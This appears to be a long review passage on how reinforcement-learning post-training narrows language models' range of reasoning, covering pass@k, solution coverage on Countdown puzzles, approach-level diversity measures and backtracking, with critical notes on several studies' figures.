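Suppose a model begins each problem by choosing between algebra and writing a program, and one parameter sets this preference for all problems. On a hard problem, only a program works, and the model writes one 1% of the time. Training on easier problems, where algebra works, then divides the odds of writing a program by 20. Pass@1 on the hard problem falls by less than one percentage point, from 1% to 0.05%, but the chance of solving it within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 12%. Training on the hard problem itself rarely counteracts this, because all eight attempts in a group nearly always fail, leaving no success to reinforce.

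*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of interference using gradients. A problem's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises its success rate fastest. If two problems' gradients have a negative inner product, a small step along either gradient lowers the other problem's success rate.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in real models. Qwen2.5-Math models can reason in code or in ordinary language. Language was initially more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva. During GRPO, language replaced code on Minerva too. Pass@256 on Minerva fell from 70.7% to 65.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 66.9% to 60.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

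They also compared pairs of checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training). Pass@128 usually fell more between the two checkpoints when the earlier one's correct solutions lost more probability. But a solution can also lose probability because the model now words the same method differently, so this correlation does not reflect interference between problems alone.

### Per-Problem Base Anchoring

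To test the boundary account, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH for 1,000 updates, with eight samples per problem. Zhou compared ordinary GRPO with a modified version, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA). In PBA, the frozen base model first attempts each training problem eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, GRPO proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, a KL penalty towards the base model replaces the GRPO update. This protected about 70% of the training problems.

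The table gives percentages averaged over three runs of each method.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with PBA | 29.0 | 73.0 | 75.6 | 97.8 |

Zhou also tested the models on 3,000 problems not used in training. On the boundary problems in this set, pass@256 fell by 39 points under GRPO and rose by about 2 under PBA. Neither method found many solutions to out-of-reach problems. The next table compares single runs of several alternatives on the same 3,000 problems.

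| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9 | 70.8 | −13 |
| PBA penalty on a random 70% of problems | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| Leaving out the problems PBA protects | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| Stopping GRPO after 300 updates | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| PBA | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |

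Even random protection reduced the loss, so some of PBA's benefit may come from doing less reinforcement learning. Choosing the right problems and adding the penalty both appear to help further.

The model never trained on these 3,000 test problems, so any losses on them must come from updates on other problems. Groups without a correct sample can explain these losses only indirectly, if training failed to reinforce rare methods that the test problems also needed.

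The figures are hard to trust. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 201 problems across all 3,000, but 654 in the boundary class alone, which is impossible if both counts cover the same problems. Zhou's first GRPO run, which lasted 1,000 steps, also has exactly the same four scores on Omni-MATH and MATH500 as the model that Yue and colleagues trained for 150 steps. By step 450, their model's pass@256 on Omni-MATH had fallen to 63.9%. Zhou doesn't explain the conflicting counts or the identical scores, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the boundary account than as a measurement of the loss.

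Zhou and Li give firmer evidence that a model can stop solving problems it once solved. They resampled 33 number puzzles that a model had solved early in training but not later. The model solved none of them in 2,048 attempts each, but it solved all 33 comparison puzzles within 64 attempts each.

### Overtraining on problems the model already solves

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues that the damage comes from overtraining, its term for more training on a problem the model already solves at large k, which adds no coverage but still makes attempts more alike. One correct sample in eight is enough for a problem to count as solved, because an estimated success rate of 12.5% implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1.

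The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the 7,500 MATH training problems. The share of groups with seven or eight correct samples rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model began solving some problems, mostly early in training, that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

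In a more direct test, the researchers updated the model only on groups with a particular number of correct samples (none, one, four or eight). Training on groups with no correct samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Training on groups with more correct samples tended to reduce pass@256 more.

Unlike GRPO, the algorithm in this test gives every wrong sample a negative advantage even when all eight are wrong. Lowering the probability of one wrong answer leaves more probability for the other answers, including wrong ones. If a wrong answer falls from 60% to 50% and the others keep their relative proportions, a second wrong answer rises from 39% to 48.75%, while a correct one rises only from 1% to 1.25%.

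Skipping problems that the model already often solved also helped. The comparison run, which used an algorithm that gives successes less weight than failures, had a pass@256 of 77.9% on Minerva. Skipping groups with at least six correct samples raised this to 80.8%, almost the base model's 80.9%, but lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 35.0%.

The paper's main remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives most weight to groups with no correct samples and none to groups with four or more. On OlympiadBench, BBG matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5%, but its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

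### Where the accounts disagree

The two accounts are partly compatible, since continued training on easy problems could erase solutions to boundary problems. Zhou's early-stopping run is consistent with both accounts. Stopping after 300 updates gave the same pass@1 as the full run but less than half the loss on boundary problems.

When all eight samples on a problem fail, PBA holds the model close to its base version on that problem, while BBG trains hardest on it. The overtraining paper calculates that even if a problem has a 99% chance of being solved within 256 attempts, eight samples will all fail 86.6% of the time. Its training on all-failure groups must therefore have included many boundary problems, yet pass@256 rose. This suggests that training on boundary problems is not always harmful, and that the type of update matters.

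The accounts also imply different results if training skips easy problems but leaves boundary problems unprotected. If overtraining causes most of the loss, pass@256 should largely recover, as it did on Minerva. If the main cause is a lack of correct samples, updates on moderately difficult problems should still put boundary problems at risk.

Neither paper separates these effects by testing the two remedies alone and in combination on the same model and data. Each used one 7-billion-parameter model and one mathematics training set, and the overtraining paper ran each method only once. Their results don't show whether either remedy would work for larger models, longer reasoning or training that mixes many kinds of task.

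## The number puzzle Countdown: where in a solution breadth is lost

When a trained model no longer produces a particular solution, it may have stopped attempting it, or it may still attempt it but make mistakes. Zhou and Li separated these two failures using a version of Countdown in which each of three or four given numbers must be used exactly once. Their example is to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9.

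A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle, counting 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 as the same step, so researchers know how many solutions exist and which ones a model missed. On ordinary benchmarks, they see only the solutions that some model wrote, and they have to judge whether two differently worded solutions are the same. Zhou and Li checked their Countdown lists against a second solver that shared no code with the first, and the two solvers agreed on all 500 puzzles.

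### Coverage in two training runs

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO that uses a second neural network to estimate the expected reward. They also tested published checkpoints from a GRPO run that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They drew 320 samples per puzzle from each checkpoint, using 150 new puzzles for the PPO run and 135 for the GRPO run. Coverage is again the share of known solutions found, averaged over puzzles. All figures are percentages.

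| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose 5.6-fold and coverage fell by two-thirds. (The paper's text gives the rise as more than fiftyfold, which contradicts its table.) More correct samples normally include more different solutions, so falling coverage alongside rising accuracy is strong evidence of narrowing.

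However, the measured loss of breadth depends on where the comparison starts. Pass@256 and coverage both climbed steeply in the first 50 steps, and even the final PPO model scores above the base model on both. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format, so its low scores are weak evidence of how many solutions it could find. Zhou and Li therefore start their comparison at step 50. This is reasonable, but the run then shows only that breadth fell from a peak that training had produced, not that the final model is narrower than the base model.

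The cleanest evidence comes from the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275. On these, pass@1 rose from 11.7% to 73.7% while coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%.

The results for the 33 puzzles described earlier, which the model solved at step 50 but not at step 275, need to be interpreted with more caution. At step 275, none of its 320 samples on any of these puzzles contained an answer that the checker could read. Training had allowed 1,024 tokens per sample and the test allowed only 256, so the model may have run out of tokens before giving an answer. When Zhou and Li cut off its failed attempts at a point where it could try again and let it continue without a hint, 11.7% of the continuations solved the puzzle, so the model could still find some solutions that it no longer reached from a fresh start.

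### Starting a solution and completing it

Zhou and Li group solutions into families by their first number and first operation. Both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 belong to the family "4 ×". The chance that a model solves a puzzle through a family is the chance that it opens that way multiplied by the chance that it then completes a solution, and training could reduce either one. If a model opens with "4 ×" in 2% of its attempts and completes half of those, it solves the puzzle this way in 1% of attempts.

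To see which one changed, they took valid solutions written by the solver and computed the probability that an early and a late checkpoint gave to each token. In the PPO run, the log-probability of tokens before the first operation fell by an average of 4.50 nats, making them about 90 times less probable. Later tokens fell by 0.28 nats, making them about 1.3 times less probable. The drop in nats was 16 times as large for the first group as for the second under PPO, and 11 times as large under GRPO.

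The opening is short, so the contrast is smaller when the loss is summed over each segment. The opening lost 8.5 nats in total, and the rest of the solution lost 3.1. Some of the loss may also reflect the solver's wording, to which the early checkpoint already assigned a low probability.

In a more direct test, Zhou and Li chose up to two solution families per puzzle, started the model's answer with a prefix such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in a valid solution from the chosen family.

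| Supplied text | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opening | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 10.4 |
| First number and operation | 11.3 | 21.2 | 13.1 | 18.8 |
| Whole first calculation | 10.2 | 27.6 | 14.3 | 22.5 |

The rise from 1.8% to 21.2% is less surprising than it looks, because supplying an opening is almost bound to help with a family that the model rarely starts. The change over training is more informative. Given the same openings, the late PPO model completed more solutions than the early one, so training had made the model better at finishing solutions that it now seldom started. The late model's 21.2% is also three times the 7.0% that a random choice among the remaining arithmetic steps would achieve.

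The prompt for this test also seems to have disrupted the PPO model. Without an opening, it solved the puzzle by any route in only 6.0% of attempts, compared with 28.5% with its ordinary prompt, so part of its improvement with an opening may come from offsetting that disruption. The GRPO model solved 43.4% without an opening, about its usual rate. Supplying an opening less than doubled the rate at which it completed a solution in the chosen family, and lowered its success by any route to 35.4%. It could complete some of the alternatives, but less reliably than the solutions it chose itself.

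Whether the model can still complete a family of solutions that it no longer starts depends on how common that family once was. Zhou and Li found 28 families that the PPO model started in at least 5% of its samples at step 50 but in none of 320 samples at step 275. When given the opening, the step-275 model completed 52.9% of attempts in these families, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model. In a broader set of 276 families that the step-275 model never started, its completion rate was only 8.7%.

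### From puzzles to mathematics benchmarks

Zhou and Li then compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 14 billion parameters with their SimpleRL-Zoo versions on GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. No program can list all the solutions to these problems, so they recorded the first complete calculation in each sample. The entropy of these first calculations fell by 30% in the smaller model and 41% in the larger one. On GSM8K, it fell by about two-thirds in both models even among correct samples, so the drop does not just reflect fewer mistakes.

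One GSM8K problem says that Henry has 110 cookies left after a series of changes and asks how many he baked last year. The smaller base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct samples. Its RL-trained version never did so in 64 samples, 53 of which set up the same kind of equation.

This narrowing did not reduce the number of problems solved within 64 attempts. Average pass@64 went from 75.4% to 76.0% for the smaller model and stayed at 77.4% for the larger. Zhou and Li also had the smaller trained model continue from first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had not reached in 64 samples. It then reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, almost the same as for all the first calculations they supplied.

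The first calculation is only a rough sign of the method. Two samples can start with the same calculation and then diverge, or start with different ones and follow the same plan. Countdown also exaggerates the importance of the opening, because only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation follow it, whereas a benchmark solution may have hundreds. Zhou and Li found that the late model's advantage in completing a Countdown solution shrank as more of the solution was left to complete.

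### Whether a model commits earlier

These results describe how much openings vary across many attempts. They do not show that a single attempt settles on one idea sooner, because Zhou and Li assign each attempt to a family by its final answer, and the model may have tried other openings first.

Their GRPO run suggests that it did. The entropy of the first step in the written reasoning fell from 2.23 to 0.08, equivalent to going from about nine equally likely openings to one. In valid final answers, it fell from 1.59 to 0.76, or from about five openings to two. Late in training, the model therefore began almost every attempt at a puzzle the same way but still reached more than one family, probably by searching further within the attempt.

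Identical openings can also make a model look narrower than it is. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 16 samples from the Qwen3-4B base model had 15.6 different openings on average (comparing the first 300 characters), while 16 from the RL-trained version had 3.2. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy on AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%. Most of the gain came from the trained model's later choices, which raised accuracy to 18.4% when added through the token-by-token combination described earlier.

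A longer opening can give a base model more of the accuracy gain from RL. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a base model came close to the fully trained model's accuracy when given the first 20 tokens of a solution from a model that kept only the main direction of RL's weight changes. Unlike "Alright", 20 tokens are enough to say how to set up a problem.

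Training can also narrow the choice of first token for little benefit. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's most likely first token on GSM8K had an average probability of 65%, while its twentieth most likely had 0.0013%. Accuracy was 87.7% when they forced the model to start with the most likely token and 85.4% when they forced the twentieth. The top token's probability kept rising during RLVR because GRPO credits a common first token for every success that follows it.

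A model can commit early to an answer as well as to an opening. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought at 11 evenly spaced points and asked the model for its answer at each. They called a chain prematurely confident if agreement with the final answer did not rise steadily along it. On commonsense questions, such chains from two 32-billion-parameter models contained an average of 0.47 logical flaws, compared with 0.17 in other chains. The differences on science and multi-step reasoning questions were only about 10%.

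Gai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown and found that some checkpoints stopped writing out their reasoning. When prompted to explain its reasoning, one such checkpoint solved 59% of 100 puzzles, compared with 98% for a checkpoint that normally reasoned at length. By their measure, 55% of the first checkpoint's chains were prematurely confident, compared with 24% of the second's. But here they measured agreement with the correct answer. A chain that never got near that answer would also show no steady rise in agreement, so the 55% probably includes ordinary failures as well as early commitment.

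### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is often the last of several training stages, any of which could reduce breadth. It usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions. Some developers add direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model their GRPO run started from, on Countdown solutions from their solver. They varied the number of solutions shown per puzzle and tested the resulting models on the same 135 puzzles.

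| Training | Pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 46.7 |
| Imitation, one solution per puzzle | 12.0 | 47.1 |
| Imitation, up to four solutions | 33.3 | 70.9 |
| Imitation, up to eight solutions | 29.3 | 76.6 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 26.8 |

Zhou and Li conclude that learning to reason correctly does not inevitably cause narrowing. But imitating one solution per puzzle only gave the same accuracy and coverage as early GRPO. The much higher coverage came from examples the researchers had deliberately spread across families. When they continued training the model trained on four solutions per puzzle with GRPO, its token entropy fell to 0.085 by the last 100 of 500 steps, so a broad start did not prevent entropy from collapsing again.

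They also followed OLMo-3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, across the six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@1 rose from 44.7% after fine-tuning to 50.8% after DPO and 61.3% after RLVR. Over the same stages, the entropy of the first calculation rose from 1.19 to 1.27 and then fell to 1.14, so RLVR reduced it by only about a tenth. But they did not measure the OLMo-3 base model, so these figures would not show any breadth lost during fine-tuning.

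Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, included that base model. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to creative writing, and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The version of OLMo-3 that reasons before answering was fine-tuned on written reasoning from just two other models, and this stage removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The later DPO and RL stages changed diversity by about four points each, in opposite directions. Models trained with RL directly from the base model kept 93%.

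This points to fine-tuning as the main cause in OLMo-3, but RL may have preserved diversity partly because it had changed the models so little. The models trained by RL alone scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, close to the base model's 56%, while the fully trained reasoning model scored 93%. Karouzos and colleagues also removed the chains of thought before measuring diversity, so they did not measure how many ways the models reasoned.

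Dang and colleagues observed the loss during fine-tuning itself. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten passes through 30,000 rephrased school and competition problems. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. On GSM8K, Gemma's samples also contained fewer distinct answers and sequences of arithmetic operations as training went on. The effect was milder when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 varied examples written by DeepSeek-R1, where pass@32 did not fall but soon rose more slowly.

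One explanation for the falling pass@k is a growing spread in success rates across problems. For two attempts, average pass@2 equals 1 − (m² + v), where m is the average failure rate across problems and v is the variance of those rates. If a model fails each of two problems half the time, m is 0.5, v is zero and pass@2 is 75%. If training cuts one failure rate to 0.1 and raises the other to 0.8, m falls to 0.45, but v rises to 0.12 and pass@2 drops to 67.5%. Longer fine-tuning had this effect on GSM8K, pushing the success rate on each problem towards zero or one. Reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned checkpoints did not restore the lost breadth.

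Imitating a strong teacher model can increase the variety of correct solutions. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro et al., 2025) grouped 256 samples per problem by similarity of wording. RL reduced the number of groups among both wrong and correct solutions, whereas imitating a strong reasoning model's solutions increased the number of correct groups. However, similar wording is an imperfect guide to method, and the number of correct groups can rise simply because more samples are correct.

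Fine-tuning can therefore reduce or increase breadth. Small models narrowed when they were trained for many passes over a limited set of examples, and also when they were trained on a large set drawn from only two teachers. Training on several solutions per problem widened coverage. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce breadth more consistently, but the loss at that stage was small in OLMo-3.

### Averaging early and late weights

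Both groups recovered some breadth by averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint. Zhou and Li averaged nine layers of their PPO model across steps 50 and 275. On 100 puzzles with 64 samples each, coverage rose from 11.1% to 15.2%. Pass@1 rose from 27.8% to 30.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking the model for a different method added only 1.4 points of coverage, and raising the temperature to 1.0 added 1.6 but lowered accuracy somewhat. Drawing half the samples from each checkpoint raised coverage to 21.1%, but pass@1 fell to 16.1%.

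Dang and colleagues had earlier averaged whole models from the start and end of supervised fine-tuning. The averaged models had higher pass@1 than the final checkpoint and higher pass@k than the early one. They were also better starting points for GRPO, reaching higher accuracy with less data than either checkpoint did.

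## Counting different approaches to the same problem

On ordinary mathematics problems, Zhou and Li had only the first calculation as a rough sign of the method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, compared whole solutions instead. They call what they measure approach-level diversity: variation in the strategies behind a model's correct solutions to one problem, however it words them. Two solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

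- **Mathematical tools:** one solution uses algebra and the other geometry, for example.
- **Structural definitions:** one solution introduces an auxiliary function and the other substitutes directly.
- **Representational viewpoint:** one solution places a figure on coordinates and the other reasons from the figure itself.

To test whether people can apply this definition, Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems from the MATH training set. They judged that half the pairs shared an approach. Each pair then went to two annotators from a group of 17 with engineering-related degrees. The two annotators agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random labelling. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves.

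They then had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach, with instructions to merge groups when in doubt. It matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, including 62 of the 64 that the annotators had agreed on. That leaves only 6 matches among the 16 disputed pairs, so GPT-5.2 is reliable on clear cases but no better than chance on borderline ones.

### Rewording that looks like a new idea

One of their problems gives a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and asks for the length of CD, the line that bisects the angle at C. Several correct solutions from the Qwen3-8B base model start by working out that D divides AB into lengths of 5 and 4. Here is how three of them continue, in shortened form:

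| Solution | Method | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| A | Formula for the length of a bisector | CD = √(15 × 12 × (1 − 9²/27²)) |
| B | The same formula | CD² = 15 × 12 × (1 − 81/729); CD² = 160; CD = √160 |
| C | Law of cosines | CD² = 15² + 5² − 2 × 15 × 5 × 3/5; CD² = 160; CD = √160 |

A common measure of diversity is the number of distinct equations in a set of solutions divided by the total number of equations. A and B together contain four equations, all written differently, so they score 100%. B and C together contain six, of which four are distinct, so they score 67%. The measure therefore rates A and B, which use the same method, as more diverse than B and C, which use different methods.

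Word overlap has the same weakness, because it registers every changed word or symbol whether or not the idea has changed. Embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers, also fail here, because all three solutions discuss the same triangle and bisector, and the change of method affects only a small part of the text. The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as a different approach, since a judge with a strict standard for difference might group all three solutions together because they start in the same way.

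Lee and colleagues found these problems throughout their data. On the median problem, the average word in a correct solution appeared in 61% of all the correct solutions. Light rewording made two solutions with the same approach less similar, by word overlap or embedding, than solutions with different approaches. The usual measures could generally distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but they were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

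### Fewer approaches after training

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of RLVR by estimating how many approaches appear on average among 16 correct samples. If a model has written 64 correct solutions, 60 with algebra and 4 with a diagram, a random 16 of them will include a diagram solution 69% of the time, so the score is 1.69. Every model is scored on the same number of correct samples, so the count does not rise just because a model is right more often.

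Researchers trained Qwen2.5 base models on MATH for 100 steps with GRPO and with three variants that also reward diversity. DQO rewards samples whose embeddings are spread out. One version of DIVER rewards differences in wording, and the other rewards differences in equations.

| Training | 3B, pass@1 | 3B, pass@32 | 3B, approaches | 7B, pass@32 | 7B, approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.2 | 60.3 | 2.30 | 66.5 | 1.96 |
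| GRPO | 27.8 | 64.4 | 1.79 | 71.7 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5 | 63.9 | 1.85 | 66.2 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2 | 65.9 | 1.52 | 72.2 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3 | 66.7 | 1.88 | 71.1 | 1.57 |

With plain GRPO, the smaller model's pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the number of approaches it used fell from 2.30 to 1.79. Pass@32 alone would have suggested that the model had become broader. However, pass@k was measured on OlympiadBench, while approaches were counted on 150 MATH problems that can be solved in at least three ways and that every 3-billion-parameter model, including the base model, solved at least 16 times. The table therefore can't show how the number of approaches changed on problems that the model only learned to solve through training.

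The drop for the smaller model is fairly well supported. Over three training runs, GRPO averaged 1.71 approaches with a standard deviation of 0.09, and a single run fell to 1.45 after 200 steps instead of 100. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found a smaller drop, from 2.13 to 1.79. The count may still be biased because it includes any sample with the right final answer. A flawed argument that happens to end correctly can therefore count as an extra approach, and base models probably write more of those.

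None of the diversity rewards preserved the base model's range of approaches. Their results overlapped with plain GRPO's over three runs with the smaller model and were worse in the single runs with the larger model. The wording of DIVER's samples became more varied during training, but 81% of that increase came from solutions that shared an approach.

Lee and colleagues then tried rewarding the model directly for using different approaches. During training, a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct samples by approach, and each sample received a bonus that was smaller the larger its group. In one version the bonus was 1/√n for a group of n, so the bonuses for eight correct samples totaled 2.8 if they all used the same approach and 4 if they split evenly between two.

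Training with this reward left the model narrower than plain GRPO did. By GPT-5.2's count, the three versions of the reward left it with 1.43 to 1.50 approaches. The Qwen judge counted more, 1.66 to 1.79, although it had counted fewer than GPT-5.2 on the untrained model. The model had apparently learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge recognized. Even the Qwen judge's counts were close to the 1.70 it found for plain GRPO. These were single runs of one small model, and a stronger judge or a different reward might do better.

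The loss matters where several approaches would work. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave models plans to follow and compared sets of 16 samples that covered either one approach or four. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, covering four approaches instead of one raised pass@16 from 69.3% to 77.0% and majority-vote accuracy from 45.0% to 57.4%. But they tested only problems they had selected for having several workable approaches. By their criteria, about a third of the MATH training problems qualify, as do almost half of the OlympiadBench problems and only 9 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems.

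Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a similar decline in a larger model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on mathematics and used a language model to group 16 responses to each of 240 questions by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops in programming. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used one of those three in all 16 responses. The counts include wrong responses, so part of the decline may come from the model dropping strategies that don't work.

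They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

### A missing comparison with the starting model

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, tested whether pass@k distinguishes two training methods with opposite effects on variety. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems, three times with GRPO and three times with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes eight samples per problem and learns to imitate its shortest correct one.

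| Measure on 100 new GSM8K problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | −0.055 |
| Change in answer entropy | +0.091 | −0.164 |
| Change in different answers per problem | +0.56 | −1.30 |
| Final pass@1 | 57.1 | 63.4 |
| Final pass@32 | 97.2 | 96.9 |

Unlike pass@32, all three diversity measures separated the methods in every run. But much of the gap in diversity comes from accuracy. Each GSM8K problem has one correct answer, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different answers. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, GRPO's were only 2% to 3% less varied.

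The GRPO-trained model's correct solutions had 15% less variety in their three-word sequences. This measures variety in wording, which Lee and colleagues found to be a poor guide to variety in approach, and hardly any GSM8K problems allow several approaches. The experiment therefore shows that a model's outputs can change in ways pass@k does not detect, but it does not show that GRPO reduced the number of methods the model could use.

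On 100 of the hardest MATH500 problems, the starting model scored higher than both GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning at every number of attempts up to 16. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning was about three points below the starting model at up to four attempts. GRPO was 0.7 points below with one attempt and 3.7 points below with 16, differences small enough to be chance. GRPO did better than rejection-sampling fine-tuning with one or two attempts because it fell less far below the starting model. GRPO did improve on the starting model on GSM8K and on easier MATH500 problems, so the comparison with the starting model has to be made separately for each level of difficulty.

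### Several approaches inside one chain of thought

So far, each sample has counted as one attempt, but a long chain of thought can contain several. If a model drops a failing approach and tries another before it answers, its samples could all start the same way and still cover as many approaches as they did before reinforcement learning.

Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, worked out when such switching helps. Suppose a model starts with approach i with probability πᵢ and succeeds with it with probability θᵢ. After a failure, it switches with probability ρ. Compared with trying the same approach again, switching changes the chance of success within two tries by

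ρ × Σ πᵢ(1 − θᵢ)(mᵢ − θᵢ)

where mᵢ is the average success rate of the other approaches. Take a model that starts with algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10% of the time, on a problem where algebra works in 10% of tries and geometry in 50%. If it never switches, it succeeds within two tries 25% of the time. If it always switches after a failure, it succeeds 55% of the time, and its strong preference for algebra no longer matters. With the two success rates reversed, switching would lower its chances from 69% to 55%.

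The calculation assumes that the model detects when it has failed. Choraria and colleagues did not test switching in real models, because a "Wait" in a chain of thought may mark a change of approach or just more reasoning about the same one.

Some evidence suggests that RLVR encourages this kind of search. In Zhou and Li's GRPO run, the model began nearly every Countdown attempt with the same step but still reached more than one family of solutions. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, based on a simplified path-finding problem. A model trained to imitate the shortest paths may not learn to turn back, whereas reinforcement learning lets it learn from its own wrong turns.

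In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) first trained models on up to 64 different correct solutions per problem, which the models had written themselves. During reinforcement learning, the models increasingly combined several approaches in one response. Unlike models at the start of most RLVR runs, these had just been taught alternative approaches.

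In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models whose chains of thought consist of possible continuations of the game. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly amplified correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it made some correct moves that had been nearly absent much more likely, but it also reinforced wrong ones. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed. These results are at most indirect evidence of wider search within a chain.

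In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate program-written solutions to mazes and then applied RLVR, which raised the model's average probability of turning back at dead ends from 0.7% to 15.4%. In mathematics, they inserted an irrelevant step into a partial solution and measured how often models recovered. RLVR raised the recovery rate by 5.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 4.2 for Gemma-3-12B.

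Yet the models also explored fewer alternatives. Saha and colleagues took 200 points partway through solutions to AIME problems and sampled 128 continuations from each. After RLVR, the average number of different continuations fell by 2.3 for Qwen3-8B and 8.0 for Gemma-3-12B. In the mazes, Qwen3-8B reached the goal in 7.6% of attempts before RLVR and 13.0% after. When the researchers blocked moves into walls, it reached the goal in 62.6% of attempts before RLVR and 39.2% after. The trained model's advantage had come from avoiding illegal moves, and without that advantage it did worse than the original model, which explored more widely.

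These comparisons start from models already trained to imitate finished solutions, so they don't show how RLVR changes backtracking in a base model. The maze solutions probably contained few dead ends, which would make the later improvement look large.

RLVR can also reduce backtracking. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model to solve logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They tested it on 100 hard olympiad problems and labeled each passage of its reasoning with a trained classifier.

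| Average per chain of thought | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative ideas to test | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Rejecting an idea and going back | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Longest run of setup, calculation and checking passages | 3.2 | 6.6 |

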